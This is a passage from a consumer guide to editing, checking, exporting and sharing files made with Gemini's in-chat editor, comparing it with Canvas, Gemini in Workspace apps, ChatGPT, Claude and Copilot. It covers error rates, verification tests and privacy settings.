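Among 3,149 slides whose appearance changed in two runs of that editor, 3.7% had a new layout defect, such as overflowing or overlapping text. At that rate, a deck of 30 altered slides would have about one slide with a new defect.

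### Guessing and misreading in newer models

The newer Gemini 4 models seem less likely than their predecessors to invent an answer. Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions that rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. The firm also uses the test to calculate a "hallucination rate", the share of questions not answered correctly on which a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know.

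In October 2026 this rate was 4% for Argon and 11% for Carbon, according to Huxiu's *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Carbon并登顶Artificial Analysis智能指数，Alphabet三季度自由现金流为负* (2026). For every 100 questions Carbon failed to answer correctly, it guessed wrongly on about 11 and declined the other 89. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 88%. Carbon guessed more than Argon but still had the highest overall score of any model on AA-Omniscience, because the test also rewards knowledge.

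The 11% rate comes from a test of direct questions, which a model can decline to answer, so it doesn't measure the share of false facts in a file. A model asked to fill in a table is more likely to write something in every cell. The October figures also don't cover Hydrogen or Neon, which Google released in November, so they are of little use for judging a free account.

Misreading is a separate problem, and none of the editing studies above tested handwritten notes. A visual reasoning test called GDP.pdf gives some idea of how the newer models do. Neon scored 33.4% at its high setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). That was five points above Carbon and in line with the best scores at the time.

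More reasoning time may not help a model interpret images better. Neon scored only 28.0% on the same test at the higher "xhigh" setting. If a page is blurred, a sharper photograph will probably help more than asking the model again to think carefully.

### Testing a budget for typed numbers

Google's help page has a sample request for a pie chart of five monthly expenses. Suppose the user asks for the same amounts in a Google Sheet with a total, and the rent then goes up by 5%:

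| Item | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | 1,200 | 1,260 |
| Groceries | 300 | 300 |
| Gas | 60 | 60 |
| Electricity | 80 | 80 |
| Internet | 50 | 50 |
| **Total** | **1,690** | **1,750** |

You can test the total by opening the file in Google Sheets and typing 1,260 over the old rent. The total should change to 1,750. If it stays at 1,690, it is a typed number rather than a formula.

The user has to make this change by hand. If Gemini raises the rent figure in the sheet, it might also type 1,750 into the total, and the sheet would then look right until the next change.

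For a total to update when an amount changes, its formula must refer to the cells that hold the amounts, as `=SUM(B2:B6)` does if they are in those five cells. The formula `=1200+300+60+80+50` also starts with an equals sign, but it gives 1,690 whatever the rent cell contains.

A second test is to add a row below the internet row for water, with a value of 40. The total should rise from 1,750 to 1,790. If it doesn't change, the sum doesn't include the new row, and the user needs to extend the formula's range.

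If the sheet has a pie chart, the rent increase is too small to test it, because it only raises the rent's share from 71% to 72%. A better test is to delete the water row and change the internet bill from 50 to 1,000. The internet slice should grow from 3% of the pie to 37%. If the chart doesn't change, it is a picture or uses data from other cells. The internet bill can then be changed back to 50.

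### How small risks add up

Suppose each edit has a 98% chance of leaving the rest of the file intact, and that one edit doesn't affect the chances of the next. The chance that two edits both leave the rest intact is 0.98 × 0.98, or about 96%. For 20 edits it is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so about a third of files edited 20 times would contain at least one unwanted change.

| Chance that one edit leaves the rest intact | 5 edits | 10 edits | 20 edits |
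|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 98% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |

The 98% is an assumption, because nobody has published the figure for the in-chat editor, but a test by Laban and colleagues gives it some support. In that test, about 62% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's chains got through 20 edits without a round trip that lost ten points or more. That works out to a little under 98% per edit, though it counts only large failures and the tasks were harder.

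Errors in real edits are not independent, either. In the same test, large failures came earlier than expected from the simple calculation, probably because some documents were harder than others. A user whose file has already gone wrong once will therefore probably have more trouble with it than the table indicates.

If the user looks through the file after every edit and corrects nine out of ten unwanted changes, the chance that an edit leaves a mistake behind falls from 2% to 0.2%. After 20 edits, about 96% of files would be free of these mistakes. A single check at the end could catch just as many, but by then Gemini may have used a wrong figure in several other places.

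Fewer edits help too, which is another reason to combine the changes to a section into one request.

### A checking procedure

The basic routine is the same for every file:

1. Before asking Gemini for a change, save a copy of the last version that you checked.
2. Read the part you asked Gemini to change, and compare it with your request.
3. Compare the rest of the file with the copy.
4. Look up every new name, date, figure and quotation in the source.
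5. Do the tests for that type of file.

| File | What to compare | What to recalculate or test |
|---|---|---|
| Document | All names, dates, amounts and quotations with the source; all other wording with the copy | Totals and percentages in the text; cross-references such as "see page 4" |
| PDF | The same, plus every value that came from handwriting or a photograph | Several points on each graph against the table; page breaks and captions at full size |
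| Spreadsheet | The original amounts, units and number of rows with the source | Change one amount by hand, add a row, and see whether the totals and charts follow |
| Slides | Text, numbers and pictures on every slide with the copy, including slides you didn't ask Gemini to change | Chart values against their data; overflowing text, slide numbers and speaker notes |
| Plain text, Markdown or code | Every changed line with the copy | Run the code; open Markdown or LaTeX in the program that will display it |

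Google Docs and Word both have a command that compares two versions of a document and marks the differences, which is much more reliable than rereading a long document. For a PDF, the user can paste the text of each version into a separate document and compare those, although this won't reveal a changed picture. For slides, opening both decks side by side is usually quickest.

A source check needs to include both comparing each fact in the file with the source, to find anything Gemini invented, and reading through the source to find anything it left out. If the source is too long to read in full, it helps to start with the figures and names that someone will act on, such as a payment date or the person responsible for a task.

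It is worth saving a copy just after correcting something by hand, as well as before each request. Kim and colleagues recommend that editing tools keep the source file and never overwrite a user's work without confirmation. Google hasn't promised this for the in-chat editor, so users should keep their own copies. It also helps to number the copies and keep at least the last one that passed every check. Version history can help once the file is in Drive.

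The user should stop asking Gemini and edit by hand when:

- They already know the exact word or number that should be there.
- Gemini has failed to make the same correction twice.
- An edit has changed something outside the requested part, and the next one does it again. In that case, go back to the last good copy first.
- Only small corrections remain, and checking Gemini's version would take longer than typing them.

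A single changed word can matter in a contract, a medicine dose or an exam paper, so it is safer to make all the final edits by hand. If Gemini has to help with the wording, you can ask for the new sentence as ordinary chat text, check it there, and paste it into the file.

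## Saving, sharing and protecting the file

After a file has been checked, it is still only in one person's chat. Export options vary by format, but most involve downloading the file or sending it to Google Drive. Downloading suits a finished file or a recipient who uses other software, while Drive is better if several people will keep working on the file.

The buttons on the preview are the safer way to export a file. Gemini also has an older "Export to Docs" command, under "Share & export" below each response. Google's *Export responses from Gemini Apps*, in a copy from March 2026, says this command saves the response in a new document, which may contain only Gemini's message about the file ("Here is your budget..."). The new document also takes the title of the chat, according to Williams College's *Saving Gemini Chats*, so it is easy to mistake for the real file in Drive.

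The same menu has some options for exporting code, though HelenTech lists no way to export code from the preview. Users with personal accounts can send Python to Google Colab and many other languages to Replit, both online coding tools. Exporting to Replit also sends the user's prompt, which may reveal information that isn't in the code.

### What survives the move

Google has not published a list of what each conversion keeps or loses. The only loss mentioned on its export page applies to tables in a chat response, which can't be exported to Sheets if they contain images. The middle column below is therefore based on what each format can normally hold.

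| Route | What should survive | What to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Document to Google Docs | Text, headings, tables | Page breaks, pictures, footnotes, and whether headings appear in the outline |
| Spreadsheet to Google Sheets | Values and column order | Formulas, date formats, and whether charts still follow the data |
| Deck to Google Slides | Text and pictures | Speaker notes, and whether text boxes and charts are editable |
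| Deck to PowerPoint | Text and pictures | Fonts, line breaks, animations |
| Deck to PDF | The look of each slide | Links and missing speaker notes; animations will be gone |
| PDF to Drive | Every page as it was | Nothing, unless someone opens it as a Google Doc, which can break the layout |
| Markdown, TXT or LaTeX to Drive | Every character | Accented letters |
| Spreadsheet to CSV | The values on one sheet | Everything else, since CSV has no formulas, formatting or extra tabs |

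Fonts cause many of the problems with PowerPoint. If the recipient's computer doesn't have the font, PowerPoint substitutes another, and a heading that fitted on one line may need two. When someone opens a CSV file, the spreadsheet program may drop leading zeros, so staff number 00417 becomes 417.

It is best to check the exported file in the program the recipient will use. If a deck is needed in both PowerPoint and PDF, the user should correct the PowerPoint version first and make the PDF from that.

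### Comments, version history and working together

Google's announcements do not mention comments, version history, simultaneous editing or permissions for individual files in the in-chat editor. Every editing method that Rijo quotes from Google involves one person in their own chat. Google may have left these features out of its two short posts, but exporting first is safer for anyone who needs them.

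Once the file is in Docs, Sheets or Slides, the owner can add people by email address and make each one a viewer, commenter or editor. Workalizer's *Troubleshooting Gemini Chat Sharing* describes this for Google Docs. Version history probably starts with the exported copy, so it wouldn't include a paragraph that Gemini deleted in the chat before the export. A PDF in Drive has permissions too, but people can't edit its text together as they can in a Google Doc.

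### Do later changes in the chat reach the exported copy?

Google does not say whether later edits in the chat change a file you have already saved. A downloaded file won't change. For files in Drive, the older export command creates a "new doc", which suggests a separate copy, but "Open in Google Sheets" could mean either a new copy or a live file that the chat also uses.

A one-word test takes a couple of minutes:

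1. Generate a one-page file containing the word "apple", and send it to Drive.
2. In the chat preview, change "apple" to "pear" by hand.
3. Reload the Drive copy. If it still has "apple", the manual edit didn't reach it.
4. Ask Gemini in the chat to change the word to "plum", and reload the Drive copy again. Gemini's edits may behave differently from typed ones.
5. Change the word in the Drive copy to "cherry", then reopen the preview in the chat.
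6. Export from the chat a second time, and see whether Drive now has one file or two.

Step 5 matters most for a team because it shows whether Gemini picks up corrections that colleagues have made in Drive. The result for a Google Doc may not hold for a spreadsheet or a presentation, so each format needs its own test.

Until someone runs the test, it is safest to assume that the two copies are separate. The team should choose one as the master copy, normally the one in Drive, and stop editing the other. If they need Gemini again, they can attach the master copy to a new request.

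### Sharing the chat instead of the file

Users can also share a Gemini conversation to show a colleague how a file was made, but this shares much more than the file. Anyone with the public link can open the conversation, and people with work accounts can also share it through Drive.

| | Public chat link | Chat shared through Drive | File shared from Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can open it | Anyone with the link, even without a Google account | The people whom the user and the organisation's Drive settings allow | The people whom the owner and any Drive settings allow |
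| What they see | Prompts and responses, plus any uploaded images | A snapshot of the chat | The file |
| What they can do | Read it, pass it on, usually continue it in their own chat | Continue it in a new chat | View, comment or edit, depending on their role |
| Changes made afterwards | Don't appear | Don't appear | Appear for everyone |

Before creating a public link, the user chooses whether to share one prompt with its response or the entire chat. Google warns that people can download any image the user uploaded to the chat, which in the study guide example would include the photographs of the student's notes. With a budget, the prompts may be more sensitive than the images. The chat would show a prompt such as "Show me the total if we don't replace Priya" even though it doesn't appear in the spreadsheet.

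Google does not explain on its sharing page what happens to a file that Gemini generated when the chat is shared. A recipient might get a working preview, a download button or only the surrounding text. Users can test this by opening the link in a private browser window, ideally using a chat whose file contains nothing sensitive. Even if the file does not appear, the recipient may see figures from it that Gemini repeated in the chat.

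A shared link shows a snapshot of the chat, so later corrections don't appear in it. If the user creates a link on Monday and corrects a salary on Tuesday, the shared page still shows the wrong salary.

Public links expire after six months by default, and users can delete them earlier under "Your public links" in the settings. Deleting any part of the chat also deletes the link. But if a recipient has already continued the chat and has their own activity saved, their copy stays in their account.

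Public links became available for work and school accounts in March 2026. Google left them off by default (*Workspace admins can allow Gemini app conversation sharing for their organizations*, 2026). If an administrator allows them and later turns them off, existing links keep working until someone deletes them in the Gemini app, according to Google's *Turn Conversation sharing on or off*.

Sharing through Drive followed in May and is on by default. Google's *Share chats, canvases, and generated media from the Gemini app* (2026) explains that it follows the organisation's existing Drive policy, so staff who can share Drive files with outsiders can also share chats with them. Android Authority calls this method more secure than a public link, which is fair if the user restricts access to named people. Those people can still read the conversation, so sharing the file is better when a colleague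 only needs the result.

### What Google keeps from a personal account

For personal accounts, the main control is Keep Activity. When it is on, Google saves chats and uploads and uses them to improve its services, including by training AI models. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* also covers text and other content that Gemini generates, so Google treats a finished budget the same way as the figures that went into it. The same probably applies to corrections typed into the preview, though the notice doesn't mention them.

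The table gives the terms in Google's privacy pages as of 26 October 2026, three days before the editor's release:

| | Keep Activity on | Keep Activity off | Temporary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long Google saves the chat | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no automatic deletion | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Use in training AI models | Yes | Only if the user sends feedback | No |
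| Human review to improve services | Some chats | Only if the user sends feedback | No |
| Human review for safety and security | Possible | Possible | Possible |

If a human reviewer has reviewed a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes the original. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. This hides who wrote the chat, but Google doesn't promise to remove names from the text, so a table of salaries would still identify the staff in it. Google tells users not to enter confidential information while Keep Activity is on.

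Turning the setting off affects only future chats, so the user has to delete earlier ones separately. While it's off, Gemini can't fetch source files from Drive, and Google doesn't say whether the button for saving a generated file to Drive still works. If it doesn't, the user can download the file and upload it by hand.

A user who has turned Keep Activity off can easily undo that protection by accident by sending feedback. If they report that Gemini added up a column wrongly, for example, Google can collect the last 24 hours of their chats with the report, including uploaded files, and keep what it reviews for up to three years. It is better to correct the column without reporting the error, at least when the file is confidential.

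Temporary chats avoid this problem because users can't submit feedback in them. They suit a short draft that the user can finish and download in one sitting. Turning Keep Activity off is not much better than using a temporary chat for a file that needs several rounds of correction, because Gemini then uses only the last 24 hours of the chat as context.

Once a file is exported from Gemini, the policies of the destination service apply to it, according to Google's export page. Deleting the chat doesn't delete the copy in Drive. Google promises in *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet* that it won't use Workspace data to train models outside Workspace without permission. But if the user later attaches the Drive copy to a Gemini chat in a personal account, the Gemini terms apply again to the contents of that chat.

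### Work and school accounts

A qualifying work or school account protects content better against outside use. Google promises that interactions with Gemini stay within the organisation, that it doesn't use the content for other customers, and that existing Workspace protections apply. As a rule, Google's staff and contractors don't review the content, and Google doesn't train its general AI models on it.

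These terms cover only qualifying accounts, which are those with certain editions of Workspace or Gemini for Education. A company email address alone doesn't prove that an account qualifies, but the administrator can confirm whether it does.

The employer gets more control in return. The administrator controls the activity settings, and users may be unable to change how long their chats are kept or even see the period. An administrator can also export the conversations. According to Google's *Export Gemini data*, the export includes the user's prompts and all three drafts that Gemini writes for each one, although the user normally sees only one draft. A work account is therefore better suited to company files, such as a budget, than to private ones, such as a letter to a lawyer about the company.

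Temporary chats may not be available. Google's August help page limited them to personal accounts, but a Workspace update lets administrators decide whether staff can use them and whether staff can delete their chat history.

### A staff budget in the wrong account

Suppose a manager needs a budget for a team of eight, with names, salaries and a 3% pay rise. She has a qualifying work account but opens Gemini in her personal account, where Keep Activity is on.

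If she notices before entering anything, she should switch to the work account. If she has no suitable work account, she should ask whether her employer allows this use. If it does, she can turn off Keep Activity, enter the staff as Post 1 to Post 8, and add the names after taking the file out of Gemini. Codes help less when a salary identifies the person, as the highest salary on a small team usually does.

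In this case, she notices after Gemini has made the sheet, which has everyone's name in it. She should stop editing there and move the file.

Opening the spreadsheet in Google Sheets will probably put it in her personal Drive. She could share it with her colleagues' work addresses, but it would still belong to her personal account, and the company could lose access if she left. It is better to download it from Sheets as an Excel file, upload that to the company's Drive from her work account and open it in Sheets. This adds two conversions, so she should change one salary to check that the total updates. The new copy also starts a new version history, whereas anyone with editing rights to the original might have been able to see earlier figures.

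She then sets the permissions on the work copy:

- The finance officer, who has to enter the final amounts, becomes an editor.
- Her own director, who has to approve the budget, becomes a commenter.
- Team leaders who only need the total get a separate PDF without individual salaries.
- General access stays restricted to the people she has added, so a forwarded link won't open for anyone else.

Sharing a separate PDF is safer than hiding the salary tab, because anyone who can copy or download the workbook can unhide the tab. She doesn't share the chat with anyone because it contains her questions about whose hours to cut.

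She can delete the old copies once a colleague has opened the new file and the totals are right. She checks "Your public links" for any link she made earlier, then deletes the chat. She also deletes the spreadsheet from her personal Drive, empties the bin there, and removes the Excel file from her computer.

If reviewers had already received the chat, Google may keep their copy for up to three years, and she can't delete it. She should tell whoever handles data protection at the company, because the salary data is about eight other people and the company may have its own rules about what to do next.

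## When another tool suits the job better

You can also write and edit with Gemini in Canvas, a workspace beside the chat, or with a separate set of Gemini tools inside Docs, Sheets and Slides. Both overlap with the in-chat editor but are better for some jobs.

### Canvas

Canvas is more than a year and a half older than the in-chat editor. Google launched Canvas in March 2025 for creating, editing and sharing documents and code (Rojas, 2026, *Google details four lesser known Gemini Canvas features*). The document stays open next to the conversation, so the user can watch it change instead of getting a whole new response for each change.

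Highlighting in Canvas works much as it does in the in-chat editor. The user selects a passage, then types an instruction in the "Ask Gemini" box beside it or in the main prompt box. Undo and redo buttons move between saved versions of the document. Google's *Create and edit documents and slides in Canvas* describes these features for Gemini Enterprise, a separate product for companies. If Canvas in the Gemini app has the same buttons, it is safer for a long text that needs many rounds of changes, because Google hasn't described a way to reverse a bad edit in the in-chat editor.

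Canvas began making presentations in October 2025. A user can describe a presentation or upload a source, such as a research report, and Gemini makes a deck with a theme and pictures. The user can then export it to Google Slides to refine it or work on it with others, according to Devicebase's *Generate presentations in the Gemini app* (2025), a copy of Google's note. Android Authority's *Gemini's Canvas tool can now turn your doc into a full presentation* (2025) reported that the feature covered both personal and Workspace accounts. Pro subscribers got it first, and Google's *Gemini Drops* said free users would get it within weeks.

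For small corrections to slides, the in-chat editor is probably better than Canvas. HelenTech describes editing slides directly in the chat editor, whereas Canvas users, according to the Enterprise instructions, type their changes to a deck in the chat box. Fixing one misspelled name in Canvas would mean asking Gemini to do it, with the risk that it changes something else too.

Google was still promoting Canvas after the new editor came out. On 23 November 2026 it published Google's *Here are 4 things you didn’t know you could do with Gemini* (2026), which suggests that it has no immediate plan to retire Canvas. Rojas lists the four uses:

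- web apps and small games
- quizzes, flashcards and other study tools made from notes or PDFs
- sales trackers, pricing calculators and task lists made from spreadsheets
- editing text by highlighting it, for example to change the tone or restructure a proposal

Only the last of these clearly duplicates the in-chat editor. The others produce something people can use on screen. A PDF suits a student who wants to read and print a study guide, while Canvas suits one who wants to answer questions and see a score.

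The word "tracker" can be confusing because Google uses it for both tools. In the in-chat editor it means a spreadsheet, but in Canvas it probably means a small web app. Suppose a shop sells T-shirts at £6 each, with 10% off orders of more than 100. In a Canvas calculator, a salesperson could type 120 and see £648. In a spreadsheet, the owner could also click on the total to see how the discount works and change it. Someone who wants a spreadsheet is better off asking for a Google Sheet by name.

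Canvas is available to all Gemini users, on the web and on phones, according to Rojas. It may help someone working on a text on a phone, where the in-chat editor handles only PDFs, though Rojas doesn't say whether every Canvas function works there. Google says work-account users can share a canvas through Drive the same way they share a chat.

Build mode in AI Studio, a more advanced Google tool, suits apps that have to run as a public service. It can put a finished app on Google's cloud servers, which is far more than a quiz or a price calculator needs.

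### Gemini inside Docs, Sheets and Slides

Gemini in Docs is a better choice than the Gemini app for changing two lines of an existing contract. It starts with a file, even one that colleagues have been writing for months, while the app produces a file from a conversation.

Google rebuilt these tools in March 2026. Google vice president Kim (2026) announced the changes in *Reimagining content creation with Gemini in Google Docs, Sheets, Slides, and Drive*. 9to5Google described the new version of Docs as "more Canvas-like" in *Google Docs upgrades now let you co-edit with Gemini* (2026). Users type a request in a bar at the bottom of the document or in a side panel, and Gemini can write a formatted first draft using their Drive files, emails, chats and the web.

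A draft based on a person's inbox can include things that its readers shouldn't see. Gemini can't open a document the user doesn't have permission to open, according to Google's *create content schedule events and coordinate tasks across Workspace* (2026), but the draft's readers may have fewer permissions than its author. A manager could ask for a project update and get a sentence based on a private email about someone's sick leave. Google's help page describes a "Source" option that shows what Gemini used, which is worth checking before sharing the document.

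#### Approving changes

To edit existing text in Docs, the user can select a passage or ask Gemini for changes across the whole document. Only that user can see Gemini's suggestions until they approve them, according to Google (2026). The user can therefore review proposed changes before they enter the shared text, which addresses the biggest problem with the in-chat editor, finding changes that nobody requested.

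Approval only helps if the user reads the suggestions. Someone who accepts forty at once still has to compare the document with an earlier version to see what changed. Because the suggestions are private, colleagues can't object to a change until it is in the document. If they need to agree on the wording, the user can put the proposed wording in a comment first.

Docs has two more tools that the in-chat editor seems to lack. "Match writing style" suggests edits to make a document by several authors sound consistent. "Match doc format" copies the fonts, colours, headings and table columns of another document, which is useful when an organisation's reports must all look the same. According to Google's announcement, Gemini in Docs has also been able to make and edit diagrams and infographics beside the text since July.

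#### Spreadsheets and slides

Gemini in Sheets can build a whole spreadsheet or edit an existing one. In Kim's example, a small business asks for a profit-and-loss dashboard, and Gemini proposes a plan for the user to approve before building it. The user can catch a missing cost or a wrong period at that stage, but approving the plan doesn't check every formula, so the finished sheet needs the same tests as one made in the chat. Google reported a 70.48% success rate on SpreadsheetBench, which is a different and older test than *SpreadsheetBench 2*.

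In Google Sheets, "Fill with Gemini" can sort customer comments into praise and complaints, or fill a column with information from the web. Google says it is nine times faster than typing for a 100-cell task, based on a study of 95 people. That figure doesn't cover accuracy, and facts from the web still need checking. Gemini in Sheets can also work out schedules under several constraints, such as staff availability and skills.

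In Slides, Gemini can add a slide that matches the style of the rest of the deck, and turn a sketch or table into an editable chart. In March, it couldn't yet make a full presentation from one prompt, a feature Google had marked "coming soon" (The Next Web, 2026). By September, Google was advertising "branded decks" that users could make without leaving Docs. According to *Less switching, more flow* (Daley, 2026), users can now ask for a document, spreadsheet or presentation from whichever Workspace app is open, including Gmail.

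#### Who has these tools

Unlike the in-chat editor, the rebuilt tools are not available to everyone. In April, Google listed these plans for Gemini in Docs:

- **Personal accounts:** Google AI Pro and Ultra
- **Business accounts:** Business Standard and Plus, Enterprise Standard and Plus
- **Schools:** Education Plus, or the Teaching and Learning add-on
- **AI add-ons:** AI Expanded Access, AI Ultra Access, Google AI Pro for Education

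The list, which covers only Docs, does not include free personal accounts or Business Starter, the cheapest business edition. At the March launch, the Sheets and Slides tools were open to AI Pro and Ultra subscribers and to companies in a test programme called Gemini Alpha, with general release to follow. An administrator can confirm what a particular edition includes now.

The Docs tools started in English, with Spanish, Japanese, Brazilian Portuguese, French, German, Italian and Korean due to follow, so the in-chat editor may work better for someone writing in Dutch. The two matching tools also have usage limits, which Google relaxed only until 15 July.

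### ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot

Gemini's main rivals can also make files. The announcements described here date from October 2024 to early 2026, and the companies may have changed these features since then. Anyone thinking of paying for one of these tools should check its current help page or try the feature on a small file first.

**ChatGPT** has a workspace called canvas, which is similar to Google's. OpenAI introduced it in October 2024 and opened it to free users that December. Users can edit text or code directly, highlight a passage for ChatGPT to change, and return to an earlier version. In 2025 OpenAI added downloads in PDF, Word and Markdown formats.

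ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released to paying subscribers in July 2025, could create spreadsheets and slide decks. At launch it could edit an uploaded spreadsheet but not an uploaded slide deck. ChatGPT for Excel puts the assistant inside the spreadsheet program, so the user can type into the cells as usual.

**Claude** has been able to create and edit Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files since September 2025. The user uploads a file, asks for a change and downloads the result. Anthropic started with paid plans and extended file creation to free users in February 2026. The original announcement didn't describe a way to edit the finished file directly in the chat, so correcting a date meant asking Claude or opening the file elsewhere. Anthropic also offers Claude inside Excel and PowerPoint. The PowerPoint version, which began as a preview for some paid plans in February 2026, reads the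 deck's layouts, fonts and slide master.

**Microsoft Copilot** is both a chat app and a set of tools inside Word, Excel and PowerPoint. The Office tools matter more for editing, because the user can type in the file and ask Copilot for changes in the same program. Microsoft added them to its Personal and Family subscriptions in January 2025, although only the subscription's owner can use them on a Family plan. Companies usually buy a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence. In October 2025, Microsoft began testing a way to create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files from the Copilot chat app on Windows.

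The table combines these announcements with what Google has published. "Check first" marks a point that the announcements don't settle.

| Tool | Files it makes | Typing into the file | Existing Office files | Phones | Plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini in-chat editor (October 2026) | Documents, spreadsheets, slides, PDFs, text, code | Yes, in the chat; spreadsheet cells are uncertain | May generate a new version from an upload | PDFs only | All, including free |
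| Gemini Canvas (November 2026) | Documents, slides, code, small web apps | Yes, for documents and code; check first for slides | Uses them as source material | Available, but check each function | All, including free |
| Gemini in Docs, Sheets and Slides (March to September 2026) | Google Docs, Sheets and Slides | Yes, in the document itself | Safest after conversion to a Google format | Google's Docs instructions are for a computer | AI Pro, AI Ultra and some Workspace editions |
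| ChatGPT (October 2024 to early 2026) | Text documents, PDFs, spreadsheets, slides | Yes, for text and code in canvas | Spreadsheets; check first for slides | Check first | Canvas free at launch; agent paid |
| Claude (September 2025 to February 2026) | Word, Excel, PowerPoint, PDF | Not announced for files in the chat | Yes | Check first | Free and paid; Office tools may need a paid plan |
| Microsoft Copilot (January to October 2025) | Word, Excel, PowerPoint, PDF | Yes, in the Office programs | Yes | Office apps can edit files; check which Copilot tools they include | Microsoft 365 subscription or company licence for the Office tools |

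For many people, the choice depends mainly on where the file already is. Converting a complicated Excel workbook to Google Sheets just to use Gemini can break something that worked before, and so can converting a shared Google Doc to Word to use Copilot.

### A one-page PDF handout

The in-chat editor suits this job best because it can edit a PDF on a computer or a phone, even on a free account. A teacher could ask Gemini for a handout about a museum trip, notice on the bus that the meeting time is wrong, and correct it in the preview.

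Claude can also make the PDF, but the teacher may have to send another request to correct it. ChatGPT's canvas is a reasonable alternative if the handout is mostly text, since the teacher can correct the wording before downloading the handout.

If the school runs the same trip every year, it is better to keep the handout as a Google Doc and export a PDF each time. A Doc is also better when the school logo has to sit in an exact place, since the preview may not let the user move pictures.

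### A shared report with several reviewers

Gemini in Docs is the better tool when several people are reviewing a document. The reviewers can comment on one shared document, while the person using Gemini sees its suggestions privately and approves only the good ones. With the in-chat editor, that person would have to take the reviewed text back into a chat and then merge the new version with everyone's comments.

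If five people are working on a charity's annual report, one of them should be responsible for requests to Gemini, so that two people don't ask it to rewrite the same page. "Match writing style" is most useful after all the sections are in, but before the trustees agree on the final wording. If it's used after they agree, it could replace a carefully chosen phrase such as "we expect to open" with "we will open", and someone might approve the change because it sounds better.

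If the reviewers use Word, using Copilot in Word avoids converting the document. A group with only free Google accounts can draft the report in the Gemini app, export it once, and make the remaining changes by hand in Docs.

### A spreadsheet model with formulas

A spreadsheet model needs a tool inside the spreadsheet program. For Google users this is Gemini in Sheets, and for a workbook already in Excel it is Copilot, Claude or ChatGPT within Excel. Most importantly, the user can then click on any cell, see its formula and correct it, which may not be possible in the chat.

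The approval step in Sheets is a good time to ask for a structure that is easy to check. For a café's budget, the owner could ask Gemini to put prices, wages and customer numbers on one tab and calculate every result from them on another. If the plan includes "estimated monthly totals" but not how Gemini will calculate them, she should ask before approving it.

A Canvas calculator could be useful later for staff who only need to enter a number and see a price. It shouldn't replace the spreadsheet, because the owner would then have to look for errors in code instead of cells.

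### A slide deck in a company template

A presentation that uses a company template is best started with the template open in the program it was made for. In Google Slides, Gemini can match a new slide to the others in the deck. Canvas generates its own theme, so someone would have to apply the company's design afterwards and fix any slide where the text no longer fits.

For a PowerPoint template, Copilot or Claude inside PowerPoint is the better choice, because importing the template into Google Slides could change its fonts and spacing before Gemini makes any edits.

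Looking right is not enough, because a slide can imitate a template without using it. A user can test this in a copy of the deck:

1. Ask for one slide with a title, three bullet points and a small table.
2. Open the theme editor in Google Slides, or the slide master in PowerPoint.
3. Change the title font on the layout that the new slide uses.
4. See whether the new slide's title changes too.

If it doesn't, the tool has probably added an ordinary text box or set the font on that slide alone. This may not matter for a deck that someone will show once, but if the company will update the deck for years, copying an existing slide by hand and asking the AI only for the words is better.
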